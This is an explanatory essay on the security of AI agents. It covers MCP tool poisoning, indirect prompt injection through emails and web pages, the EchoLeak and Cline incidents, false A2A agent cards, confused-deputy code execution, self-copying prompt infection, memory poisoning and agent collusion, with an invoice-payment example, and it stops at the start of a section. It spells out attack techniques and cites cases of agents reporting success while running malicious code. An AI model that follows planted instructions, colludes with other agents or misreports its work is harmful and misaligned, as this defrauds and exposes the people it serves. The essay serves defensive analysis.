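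Some MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), have vulnerabilities in their code, and some have hostile instructions planted in their tool descriptions, which is called tool poisoning. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a study that looked for the two problems separately. A general-purpose code analyser found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 583 servers, and a second scan found tool poisoning in 5.5% of a random sample of 83. The second figure represents only four or five servers, too few for a good estimate of how common tool poisoning is.

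### What the model reads in an MCP exchange

Suppose some suppliers start to bill in euros, and the company adds a currency converter that an outside developer publishes as an MCP server. The assistant's software now connects to three servers, for the mailbox, the ledger and the converter. With each of them it goes through the same exchange:

1. Discovery. The software sends the server a `tools/list` request.
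2. Description. The server returns a definition of each tool. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, this includes a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which sets out the inputs that the tool expects. The software copies the definitions into the model's context.
3. Call. When the model's output requests a tool, the software sends the server a `tools/call` message with the inputs that the model chose.
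4. Result. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the software adds to the context.

| Text | Does the model read it? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for the list of tools | No | The company's software |
| Tool names, descriptions and notes on inputs | Yes, before it handles any invoice | Whoever publishes or runs the server |
| Inputs to a call | The model writes them | The model, influenced by everything in its context |
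| Result of a call | Yes | The server's operator and whoever supplied the data, such as the sender of an email |

Outsiders can therefore reach the model through a tool's description, the notes on its inputs and the results it returns, as *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out. The protocol does not limit a description's length or content, and text from all three servers enters the same context as the finance staff's instructions.

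The first version of the Model Context Protocol specification, from 2024, says that there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a tool call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, which the invoice company has chosen not to follow.

### Hostile content in a tool result

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions can arrive through a server that is not malicious. For example, a mailbox server works as intended when it passes on an email that an attacker wrote.

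Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", uses "lethal trifecta" to describe a combination of capabilities that lets an agent leak data. His *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a 2025 demonstration by PromptArmor of an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming environment with a built-in agent. The agent read a web page that looked like a software integration guide but contained instructions in type one pixel high. It then collected credentials and code from the user's workspace and sent them out by having a browser agent visit a malicious site. PromptArmor showed that the attack worked but did not show that anyone had been harmed by it.

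A tool result may be an especially good place for an attack because it is the newest text in the context when the model produces its next output. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested attack texts written for tool results by moving them into tool descriptions. Against one model, Qwen3-8b with its reasoning mode on, they succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written for descriptions. The paper suggests that the moved texts failed because they gave a command but no occasion to carry it out. Testing an agent only with hostile emails therefore reveals little about how it handles hostile tool descriptions.

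### Hostile instructions in a tool description

Invariant Labs, a security company, described tool poisoning in April 2025 and demonstrated it against Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor. In the invoice example, the converter's description would contain a true statement that it converts euros to pounds, followed by a false rule about payments. Wang and colleagues found that an effective rule specifies when it applies, the harmful action, and a plausible reason for it. For example, a rule could require changing the account number for any payment to a supplier and give a compliance requirement as the reason.

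The model reads this rule on every run, even when no invoice is in euros, so the rule can affect payments without the model ever calling the converter. The harmful step goes through the ordinary payment request, and the company's log shows a familiar tool used for its usual purpose. The converter's developer has therefore gained some influence over payments, even though the converter has no access to them.

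Two studies have measured how often this works:

| | Wang and colleagues | Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 20 model settings from 2025 or earlier | 18 models, run in July 2026 |
| Legitimate tools | 353, from 45 live MCP servers | 5, for files and web requests |
| Tests | 1,348 malicious cases | 45 scenarios, 9,720 runs in all |
| What counted as success | The model requested the harmful action through a legitimate tool | The software sent a harmful tool call, or a request reached the researchers' server |
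| Overall success rate | 36.5% | 22.9% |
| Lowest | 5.1% (Qwen3-14b, reasoning off) | 0.4% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Highest | 72.8% (o1-mini) | 49.7% (Amazon Nova Pro) |

In *MCPTox*, attacks that kept the user's intended call but changed one of its inputs, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. Attacks that made the agent take an extra, unrelated action succeeded 26.7% or 36.7% of the time, depending on what triggered them. The first result is the most worrying for the invoice company, because an attacker could change the account number on a payment while leaving the supplier and sum correct. Shaikh and Montaruli also got their highest rate, 51.9%, from an attack on a tool's inputs, though that figure comes from a single scenario.

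Shaikh and Montaruli went further than the earlier study by running the tools. They planted a secret in a file, gave the agent a harmless task and monitored their own server for incoming requests. Of the 2,113 successful attacks, 742 produced a request that reached this server, and 255 of those requests, or 2.8% of all scored runs, contained the secret. This figure probably underestimates theft, because about half of the successful attacks sent their call to a dummy tool on the malicious server, which only recorded the call. A real attacker running that server would have received whatever the call contained.

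Newer models from some developers resist attacks much better. In *MCPTox*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised and refused attacks more often than any other model, but still in under 3% of cases. A year later, Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs and failed in only eight. Wang and colleagues had concluded that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Shaikh and Montaruli's figures for the French company Mistral fit that conclusion, with failure rates of 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 and 43.7% for its successor. But the rates for Anthropic's models fell from 12.5% and 14.5% for two older ones to below 2% for three newer ones. A developer's training goals therefore seem to matter more than capability. However, Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that they used published attack techniques, which may have been in the newer models' training data.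 Attackers who adapt could succeed more often, as they did against published prompt-injection defences.

I would be wary of reading either column as a property of a model. DeepSeek-R1 failed 70.9% of the time in *MCPTox*, while a model of the same name failed 3.6% of the time in the 2026 study, which used different tasks, attack texts and surrounding software. Shaikh and Montaruli also didn't measure how well each model performed its tasks without an attack, so a model that seldom manages a series of tool calls would look safe because it couldn't complete the attack. Recognising an attack doesn't always stop a model from going along with it. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model's output identified the prompt injection and then requested the harmful call anyway.

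### Who should check the descriptions

Most developers build agents with a framework, ready-made software that connects a model to its tools. Shaikh and Montaruli tested every model with 11 frameworks and with OpenAI's programming interface alone. Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of these 12 set-ups, including the one without a framework. None inspected tool descriptions for hostile instructions. Pydantic AI and AG2 had lower rates, but only by accident. Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked attacks that imitated a legitimate tool, and AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks requested.

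Checking tool descriptions is only partly effective. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner that looked for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios, but also flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine had a good reason to mention another tool, such as to say that it suited certain files better. The attacks that the scanner missed included some that were phrased as policy or written in another language, and some that kept the hostile text out of the description.

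Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about weaknesses of this sort to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on MCP content exactly as it receives it and is the wrong place for validation. Microsoft replied that an attacker targeting its AutoGen framework would already have to control an MCP server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted. The maintainers of MCP's own developer kit said the responsibility lies with the application that uses the tools.

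Microsoft's answer is partly convincing, since people don't generally blame an operating system when its owner installs a malicious program. But the company in the example agreed to trust the converter with exchange rates, and nothing in that decision suggested that the developer could influence payments. If "trusted" means trusted with everything the agent can do, companies need to know that before they connect a server, and most would then connect fewer servers.

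### Packages that turn hostile later

A company that carefully reads a tool's description has checked only one version of it. The developer can change the tool later, or a criminal can take over the developer's account and publish a new release. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) notes that Invariant Labs called such later changes a "rug pull" and counted them as a form of tool poisoning.

MCP lets a server announce legitimate changes to its list of tools, and the agent's software then fetches the new definitions. To catch malicious changes, the software could store a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of each description when someone approves it, and stop if a later hash differs. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined does this. The check would also cover only the description. The operator of a remote server could still change the code behind it, so that the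 converter starts returning hostile text along with its exchange rates.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the revision after November 2025 requires that lists of tools no longer vary between connections. This will make honest servers easier to review, but a hostile server could ignore the rule and show reviewers a different, harmless list.

A malicious package that runs on a company's own machine may not need the model to do harm. It runs with whatever access the machine gives it, like any malicious program. Agents add to this old problem because people extend them with so many add-ons from strangers. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offer over a million such add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw and similar agents, and that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. These were real attacks rather than laboratory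 examples, but the count doesn't measure how many people installed them or how much harm they did.

An attacker can also use an agent to compromise a software supply chain. AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta*, drawing on a March 2026 post by Willison, describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding tool. Cline's developers used an AI bot to sort the problem reports that users filed on GitHub, and an attacker put hostile instructions in the title of a report. The bot read the title and could run commands, and the attacker used its workflow to get the credentials for publishing Cline's package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. A malicious release of the package followed.

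This was a real attack in which someone stole working credentials and used them to publish hostile software to Cline's users. The release alone doesn't establish that those users lost data or money. But a single line of text, a title read by a bot that sorted reports, led to an attack that affected people who had never used the bot and had no reason to know it existed.

### Legitimate tools with too much access or the wrong inputs

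An agent can do harm with a legitimate tool that has more access than the task needs, even when no server is malicious and no package has been tampered with. AgentWiki quotes an analysis of an attack on a database agent in which "no database permissions were violated". The permissions were too broad, so the agent could follow a malicious prompt without breaking any rule the database enforced. If the invoice assistant's ledger search returns any supplier's records, an email from one supplier can lead the assistant to fetch another's prices, and the ledger will process this as an ordinary search.

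The inputs may also be wrong. A tool's schema can require an account number to have eight digits, but it can't ensure that the number belongs to Harrow Paper, because it specifies only the input's form. The fraudster's account number would pass this check, and so would the right number with two digits swapped. The check on form may also be missing. One of the reports that LangChain rejected concerned a function that skipped schema validation for all MCP tools, behavior the maintainers described as working as intended.

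Inputs can be wrong even when there is no attacker. If a supplier sends a corrected invoice, for example, the assistant might pay both the old and the new one. OWASP counts ambiguous prompts, excessive privilege and poisoned inputs as causes of tool misuse in its 2025 list of agent risks, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) summarises. Grouping these causes is convenient for a risk register, but each needs a different fix.

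Some harm appears only when tool calls are combined. An assistant that reads a company's ledger and answers its suppliers could leak one supplier's prices by reading them and then writing to a rival supplier, though neither call looks wrong alone. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes single-tool from cross-tool risks and proposes policies that consider the session's history as well as the current call.

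### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simple condition for when a combination of tools can leak data. An agent is open to data theft if it has all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away.

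Stealing data through an agent requires untrusted content that carries the attacker's instructions, private data that the attacker wants, and an outward channel for sending that data. The attack fails if any of the three is missing. Without the channel, for example, the agent may still fetch a secret but can't send it to the attacker.

People create this combination without noticing, because each tool seems reasonable when they add it. Willison is particularly worried that MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources. Even one server can be enough. His example is GitHub's own server, which could read public issues that anyone may file, read private code, and open public pull requests. The outward channel is the easiest of the three to overlook. A tool that loads an image from a web address sends that address to a server, and the address can contain stolen text.

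EchoLeak worked in this way. It was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account of its discoverers, Aim Labs. The attack went as follows:

1. An outsider sent an employee an email. The text was worded as advice to its human reader, so Microsoft's detector for prompt injection let it through.
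2. The email covered many workplace topics. When the employee later asked Copilot about one of them, the search was likely to retrieve it along with genuine company documents.
3. The model followed the email's instructions, picked out sensitive information from its context and wrote it into the address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image. The address got past a filter meant to remove outside links and went through a Microsoft service that the browser's rules allowed, and so the information reached the attacker's server.

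Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question. The browser then turned part of Copilot's answer into a request to an outside server. Because Copilot had no tool for sending messages in this attack, a company that checked only its list of tools for ways to send data out would have missed this one.

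EchoLeak was a demonstration. Aim Labs reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The vulnerability became public in June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international catalogue of known flaws. In the record that GCVE (2025) reproduces, Microsoft rates the severity of what the attack could have done at 9.3 out of 10, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none". Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

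Willison lists more than a dozen products with weaknesses of this type and observes that the vendors usually fixed them by closing the outward channel. This is sensible because the vendor controls the channel but can't reliably control what the model does with an email. However, the first three steps of an attack like EchoLeak still work, so an attacker who finds another channel can use them again. A company that assembles its own agent from several MCP servers also has no vendor to close the channel for it.

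### The invoice assistant with one element removed

The invoice assistant has all three elements. It reads strangers' emails, searches the ledger and answers mail. An email could therefore lead it to look up what the company pays Harrow Paper's competitors and send the prices back in a polite reply. Removing any one element should stop this, but other harms remain:

| Element removed | How the company might do it | What happens to the data leak | Harms that remain |
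|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Cut off the assistant's access to the ledger | Ledger records are safe, but other suppliers' emails and the assistant's notes are still private data | Payments to a false account, now with no record to check them against |
| Untrusted content | Accept invoices only as fixed fields in a supplier portal, and connect only tools that the company controls | The attacker has no free text in which to plant instructions | False details from a stolen supplier login, miscopied numbers, double payments |
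| Outward channel | Stop the assistant from answering mail, and strip links and images from its summaries | The assistant can't email the prices | Payments to a false account, double payments, false notes in memory |

The first row is the least attractive. It protects the company's records, but without the ledger the assistant can't compare an invoice with an order, which is the check that catches forged invoices. The second row prevents most attacks by strangers, but it requires asking every supplier to use a portal. It fails if the company forgets that tool descriptions are also untrusted content and connects the outside developer's converter to the new system.

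In the third row, the payment request can also leak a small amount of data. If the assistant can fill in the payment's reference field, the recipient can read what it writes there. The field is too short for a price list but could hold a password.

The fraudulent payment is still possible in the first and third rows because it doesn't require a data leak. The fraudster already knows the account number and needs nothing from the ledger. A harmful payment requires only a distorted request, whether the cause is a lie in an email, a poisoned description or a model's mistake, and the authority to have it carried out. Willison's condition concerns data theft, so a company that used it as a general safety test would approve an agent that could empty the company's bank account.

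The same caution applies to the "Agents Rule of Two" from researchers at Meta. According to AgentWiki, an agent may have at most two of the three properties in a session unless a person supervises it. If the company counted only Willison's three properties, an assistant that read strangers' mail and requested payments but had no access to private data would satisfy the rule.

Changing the payment tool's inputs would do more against this fraud than removing any of the three elements. At present the model fills in a payee, an account number and a sum. If it could supply only an order number from the ledger, and ordinary code looked up the supplier's account and the amount due, the model would have no field in which to put the fraudster's account number, whatever it had read. It could still choose the wrong order or request the same payment twice, so the code would have to check for both.

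## Security risks between agents

A company that limits what its assistant can put in a payment request still has to consider the agent that receives the request. That agent belongs to the payment provider, runs on its own model and sends text back to the assistant.

Agent-to-agent risk arises from the exchange between agents, so a reviewer who examined each agent alone would miss it. For example, an assistant might send a properly formed request for a fraudulent payment, which a payment agent then correctly carries out. A bug in the payment agent's login code is a different kind of risk, because a review of that agent alone could find it. Research on agent-to-agent risk is newer than research on prompts. In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey mainly of work from 2022 to 2025, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) rate the study of interaction risks in multi-agent systems as largely exploratory.

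### What passes between agents in an A2A exchange

Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, reduces the Agent2Agent protocol to four objects: a card that describes an agent, a message, a task and an artifact, which is whatever the task produced. If the invoice assistant uses the protocol to have Harrow Paper paid, the exchange runs like this:

1. Description. The assistant's software fetches the payment agent's card, normally from a fixed address on the provider's website. The card gives the agent's name, a description, its skills, the addresses that accept requests and the login methods it supports.
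2. Authentication. The software identifies itself by one of those methods, such as a secret token or a digital certificate. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the receiving agent to check on every request what the caller may do, but leaves the rules to whoever runs that agent.
3. Message. The software sends the request, which can contain text, files or structured data. Here it asks for £1,840 to go to Harrow Paper for invoice 4471.
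4. Task. The payment agent opens a task and reports its state, such as working, completed, failed or waiting for more input. A report can include an explanation in ordinary language.
5. Result. The payment agent returns an artifact, in this case a confirmation of the transfer.

The payment agent's model reads the message, and the assistant's model may read everything the payment agent sends back. *Agent2Agent (A2A) Samples*, a collection of example code for the protocol, warns developers to treat the cards, messages, artifacts and task statuses of any agent they don't control as untrusted input, since any of these could contain a prompt injection.

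Authentication doesn't remove that risk. A valid token shows the payment provider that the request came from the company's assistant, but the token is still valid if the assistant copied a fraudster's account number from an email. The specification also requires agents to validate their inputs, but that check, like a tool's schema, can't determine whose account a number belongs to. Likewise, the company can be certain that a status report came from its payment provider and still have no reason to follow instructions in it.

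### Impersonation and false capability claims

The card tells the assistant's software where to send its requests, so a criminal who can substitute a false card can receive them. Unit 42, the research unit of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes rogue agents whose cards imitate a legitimate agent's skills and use a similar or slightly misspelt name. Ghumare describes a variant in which the false card copies a trusted one and changes only the address. The criminal would learn the company's payment details and could return a false confirmation. Harrow Paper would then remain unpaid, although the evening summary would list its invoice as settled.

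The publisher can add a digital signature to the card, computed from its contents with a private key, so that any later change to the card makes the signature check fail. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that the signature stays with the card when software stores it or obtains it through a registry, whereas an encrypted connection only authenticates the transfer. But the specification makes signatures optional, and a valid one shows only that nobody has altered the card since the key's owner signed it. The company must decide separately whether to trust that owner, because a fraudster who sets up a firm with a similar name can also produce a valid signature.

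An agent can also misrepresent its abilities under its own name. The specification describes a skill as "largely a descriptive concept", and Ghumare points out that a model or the developer's own routing rules must match each task to an agent. If a model makes the choice, an agent can get chosen by exaggerating its abilities. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* proposes such an attack, in which someone who has broken into one agent exaggerates the abilities on its card so that the orchestrator picks it for every task and sends it the user's data.

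The card's text can do harm before any work begins. In a travel-booking demonstration in Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026), a model read a poisoned card and produced a plan whose first step sent the traveller's name, itinerary and payment card details to an outside address given in the card. Keysight sells test software that simulates this attack, and a single demonstration does not show how often it would work on other systems. The invoice company can avoid much of the problem because it has already chosen a payment provider. It can fix the provider's address in the assistant's settings instead of letting a model choose one.

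### Hijacking a more powerful agent

Developers often give the agent that reads strangers' text few powers and keep the powerful agents away from that text. This looks like a safe division of labour. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, found a way around it that uses the reports agents send one another about their progress. Their simplest attack has five steps:

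1. A user asks the system to show the contents of a file, perhaps a saved email attachment.
2. The orchestrator gives the job to an agent that can read files.
3. The file's text imitates an error message. It claims that the reader lacks permission and must run the file as a program to obtain a key. The attacker's program comes after it.
4. The file-reading agent passes the false error to the orchestrator.
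5. The orchestrator tells a different agent, which can run code, to run the file. The program gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

The code-running agent receives an instruction from its orchestrator, with no sign that it originated with an attacker. Triedman and colleagues describe this as a confused-deputy attack that launders the attacker's request. The attack exploits the adaptability that makes these systems useful, because an orchestrator that ignored error reports could not recover from real errors.

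The experiment covered three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with settings close to their defaults. AutoGen ran with three different orchestrators. The attack texts imitated three kinds of error, the users' requests came in two wordings, and the researchers ran every variant ten times. They counted a success when the system tried to run the attacker's program. These are the results for systems built on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

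| System | Malicious local file | Malicious web page that leads to a download |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 97% | 58% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 95% | 65% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 87% | 73% |
| CrewAI | 68% | 62% |
| MetaGPT | 8% | 90% |

When the user directly asked these systems to run malicious code, the ones using GPT-4o never ran it and explicitly refused 72% of the time. A model's refusal of a direct request is therefore poor evidence of how a system built on that model will behave.

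The paper reports average success rates of 45% to 64% for the web attack across all models. For AutoGen, however, the web attack averages match the model-by-model results for the local file attack, and vice versa, so one set of figures seems to be mislabeled. Switching the labels would change which attack looks stronger against AutoGen, but both would still succeed more than half the time on average.

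Triedman and colleagues also claim that their attack works where indirect prompt injection fails, because three earlier injection texts succeeded 1% of the time or less. The distinction is partly a matter of naming, since a false error message that gets a system to run a program fits the usual definition of indirect injection. Three fixed texts are also a weak comparison, because fixed lists of attacks badly underestimated how often adaptive attacks succeed. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones might resist better, as some did with poisoned tool descriptions.

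Individual runs show how these systems came to run malicious code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, but the file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered the program to be run. Another AutoGen system, after describing a harmless file, explored the folder unprompted and ran a malicious file it found there. A reviewer who tested only the coding agent would have rated it well for the refusal and the warnings, even though the systems still ran the malicious code.

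An attacker could use the same pattern to take the company's money without any code. Suppose a fraudster's invoice contains a fake bank notice saying that the last transfer to Harrow Paper failed and must be resent to a new account. The assistant might report a failed payment and request a correction. The payment agent would then receive a seemingly routine request from an authenticated client.

### Instructions that copy themselves

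A hijacking of this kind needs only one false report. An attacker who needs several agents can write text that makes each agent pass the instructions on. Lee and Tiwari (2024) built an early version of this attack in *Prompt Infection*. Their text tells an agent to drop its original task, gives each type of agent a job suited to its tools, and carries a shared note that collects data along the way. It ends by telling the agent to repeat the whole text in its output, so the next agent reads it and does the same.

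Researchers tested a self-copying attack on chains of agents using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with synthetic emails, PDFs and web pages. When every agent could read the full message history, self-copying raised the success rate for scams, malware links and manipulated content by about 14% with GPT-4o and roughly tripled it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with a non-copying attack. When agents could read only part of the history, self-copying attacks succeeded about 20% less often, while non-copying attacks rarely got past the second agent. Limiting agents' access to each other's messages therefore makes self-copying attacks less successful but doesn't stop them.

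GPT-4o was better at ignoring the attack text, but once compromised, it copied the text and carried out the malicious tasks more accurately. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more resistant overall, partly because it made more mistakes. Lower competence therefore gives an agent some protection from attacks like this one, but it is not a desirable defence.

A second experiment measured spread in simulated towns, where agents talked in random pairs and one agent started with the attack text in its instructions. The text reached all ten agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 in the largest after about 10.7, so five times as many agents took only 2.3 times as long. If each agent talks to one other per turn, the number carrying the text can at most double each turn, so reaching 50 agents takes at least six turns (log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6). Growth slows towards the end because more of the conversations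 are between agents that already have the text. Because one agent had the text from the start, the experiment doesn't measure how easily an outsider could introduce it.

Lee and Tiwari also tried marking each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. On its own, the label reduced the attacks' success rate by only 5%. Combined with a special symbol that separates users' text from agents' text, it stopped every attack in the test. But they wrote those attacks by hand, and they acknowledge that automatically generated ones might get through. Adaptive attacks have beaten similar ways of marking text in single agents, so stopping every handwritten attack is weak evidence that the defense is secure.

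### Poisoned shared memory

If agents share a memory, an attacker can mislead one through another even when the two aren't communicating. Suppose the assistant shares notes with a second agent that answers suppliers' questions. A fraudster asks the second agent about an invoice and claims that Harrow Paper has changed banks. The agent saves this claim in the notes. The next month, the assistant retrieves it while preparing a payment, even though the fraudster never messaged the assistant.

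Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, cites an attack called MINJA that plants false records in an agent's memory just by sending it queries, with an injection success rate of 98.2%. That rate measures how often a false record gets into memory, but the record can do harm only if the agent also retrieves it at the right time and acts on it.

Attackers may be able to influence retrieval too. Agents in Lee and Tiwari's town retrieved three memories at a time, partly according to how important a model had rated them. GPT-4o gave the attack text an average importance of 1.94 out of 10. Adding one sentence telling any model that rated the text to give it a 10 raised the average to 10.00. Without that sentence, the attack died out after three turns because other memories displaced it. Each agent had its own memory, so the attack text had to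 spread by conversation. In a shared memory that used the same ratings, one highly rated record could reach every agent.

Delayed attacks are hard to test for. Chu found no benchmark that covers attacks that build up across sessions, although one person classified all the papers in the survey and others might have sorted some differently. The invoice company's agent could therefore pass every published test and still be unsafe after it has accumulated a month of notes.

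### Error cascades

False information can also spread when nobody planted it. The assistant might misread £1,840 as £18,400. The payment agent pays that sum, a bookkeeping agent records it, and a forecasting agent raises next year's budget for paper. These three agents all handle their input correctly. The mistake is now in a payment record and a budget, and the assistant could later retrieve either one as confirmation that Harrow Paper's invoices are usually that large.

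The chance of some error grows with the length of the chain. If each of five agents introduces an error in 2% of cases, independently of the others, and no agent corrects anything, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096, or nearly 10%.

A real chain could do better, since a bookkeeping agent might notice that the payment is ten times the order. It could also do worse if later agents state a doubtful figure more confidently. The assistant may have written "probably £18,400, scan unclear", and the next agent's summary may keep only the figure. A structured field for uncertainty, which the software copies without rewriting, would at least preserve the warning.

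### Collusion and shared mistakes

Agents collude when they coordinate on an outcome that the people responsible for them would reject. For example, a payment agent might signal to an assistant that it doesn't check small payments, and the assistant might then split a large invoice into small ones. Agents can also make the same mistake without colluding. Two agents may misread the same blurred digit because they use the same model, or because the scan is bad enough to mislead any model.

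A common cause, an error cascade and collusion can all produce the same outputs, so investigators have to change the conditions to distinguish them. If they cut all contact between the agents, including shared files and memory, and the matching behaviour continues, a common cause is the likely explanation. If it stops, the agents were influencing each other, but this could still be an error cascade. Investigators would have evidence of collusion if one agent's behaviour depended on the other's cooperation, for instance if an assistant split invoices only when a particular payment agent would receive them. Hidden messages would strengthen the case, though agents could also coordinate openly.

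An attacker can also make agents coordinate. The agents that carried Lee and Tiwari's text worked together by following a plan the attacker had written. Removing the text would end their cooperation, whereas agents that had learned to coordinate in training might start again. Chu lists collusion among the threats to agents and considers it severely under-studied. Xu and colleagues also list it. A company investigating why two agents agree should first look for a shared model, a shared document or a copied error, since these explanations are simpler and easier to check.

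### Two agents that pass review and leak together

A company might try to prevent data theft by dividing its assistant in two. A records agent can search the private ledger but can't send anything outside the company. A correspondence agent reads suppliers' emails and answers them but can't search the ledger. A reviewer then applies Willison's test for data theft to each agent:

| | Records agent | Correspondence agent | Both, if they can exchange messages |
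|---|---|---|---|
| Can read the private ledger | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reads strangers' text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can send messages outside | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result of the review | Pass | Pass | Fail |

A rival of Harrow Paper emails the company to ask what it pays for paper, claiming to need the figure to correct a quotation. The correspondence agent asks the records agent for the price. The records agent provides it, since its instructions allow it to share prices with the company's other agents, and the correspondence agent includes it in the reply. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions. Chu describes this type of harm as arising from the combination of authorised actions.

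Lee and Tiwari's test of data theft divided the work the same way. The attack needed one agent to read the infected document, another to read a file of synthetic personal data, and a third to write the code that would send the data out. In this test, self-copying became a disadvantage as the chain grew longer, and simpler attacks did about 8% better on average, probably because copying the text added work to an already complicated job.

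A review has to check that, across the whole system, private data has no route to an unauthorised recipient except through a control that blocks it. Reviewers can test this by drawing a diagram with a point for every agent, data store and outside party, and an arrow wherever information can pass from one to another. In the example, arrows run from the ledger to the records agent, then to the correspondence agent, then to any supplier. Data can leak along this path to a supplier who shouldn't see it unless a control on one of the arrows blocks it. For instance, ordinary code between the two agents could release only the status of the asking supplier's own invoices. For payments, reviewers should instead follow the arrows from strangers' text to the bank transfer.

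Checking agents in pairs isn't enough, because a route can pass through any number of agents. Ten agents that can all message each other have 90 one-way connections, though a simple program can search these for routes. Finding all the connections is harder. A shared folder or memory creates some that don't appear in any list of messages, and an outside agent connected by A2A has unknown connections of its own. It is safest to assume that anything that enters such an agent could reach anyone.

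This test is deliberately pessimistic, since data may never take a route that appears on the diagram. Applied without exceptions, it would forbid most useful systems, including any that tells a supplier whether an invoice has been paid. The test is useful for showing where a control has to go. A check on all outgoing mail covers every route that ends in an email, so Chu's argument that a defence at one component can't detect an attack routed through another is too strong as a general rule. An agent could still get a price past that check by writing the number in words.

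### A second agent as a checker

Adding an agent to check another agent's work can also reduce errors. Some evidence for redundancy in general comes from a comparison that Zaharia and colleagues cited, in which taking the most common of 32 answers helped raise Gemini's exam score, though the prompts also differed. All 32 answers came from one model, so checking can be useful even when agents share a model. Voting removes mistakes that vary between attempts but keeps those that the model makes nearly every time. The exam also involved no attacker, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to fraud.

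How much a checker helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the agent it checks:

chance of an undetected error = chance that the first agent errs × chance that the checker misses it, given that error.

Suppose the assistant gets 2% of payment requests wrong and a checker misses 10% of those errors. Then 0.2% of requests go through with an undetected error. Now suppose half of the assistant's errors come from scans that also mislead the checker every time, and the checker still misses 10% of the rest. The checker then misses 55% of errors overall, and 1.1% of requests go through with an undetected error. A test that used only clear scans would have given an estimate of 0.2%.

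Shared inputs are a greater risk when there is an attacker, who can target both agents with one text. In Lee and Tiwari's experiment, the model that rated memories was in effect a checker, and a single sentence in the text it was rating determined its verdict. An orchestrator that learns about a file only from another agent's report also has little basis for checking that report. A checker can also simply be inaccurate. Triedman and colleagues tried using GPT-4o-mini to sort their logs for signs of successful attacks, but it missed far too many. GPT-4o-mini is small and now old, but the result shows that a checker needs testing on known failures before anyone relies on it.

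A checker for the invoice company should therefore work from different evidence. It could compare the account numbers in the proposed payment and the ledger record without ever receiving the supplier's email. Instructions in the email could not then reach the checker directly, and a false claim about a new bank account would show up as a mismatch, provided that nobody could use the same claim to change the ledger. Using a model from another developer may further reduce shared mistakes, but it gives little protection if both models rely on the same false information. The checker also needs the power to stop the payment; the coding agents that wrote warnings into malicious programs had no comparable power. Ordinary code can compare the account numbers, since this requires no judgement, leaving a second model for questions such as whether the goods on the invoice match the order.

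## Identity, permissions and enforced limits

Code can stop a false payment by comparing two account numbers, without judging whether an email is honest, but it needs more information to decide whether to allow each request an agent makes. Authentication establishes who is acting, as when the payment provider checks that a request carries a credential only the assistant should hold. Authorisation determines what that party may do, such as request payments but not edit bank details. Delegation concerns whose authority the party is using, since the assistant has no money of its own and acts for the company's finance manager. Accountability concerns who answers for the result, which for an agent must be a person or an organisation.

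A system can get identity, permissions or enforced limits right and still fail on the others. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov raises the case of an agent that presents a valid passkey (a kind of cryptographic login) although nobody has verified what it intends to do.

### What a shared credential hides

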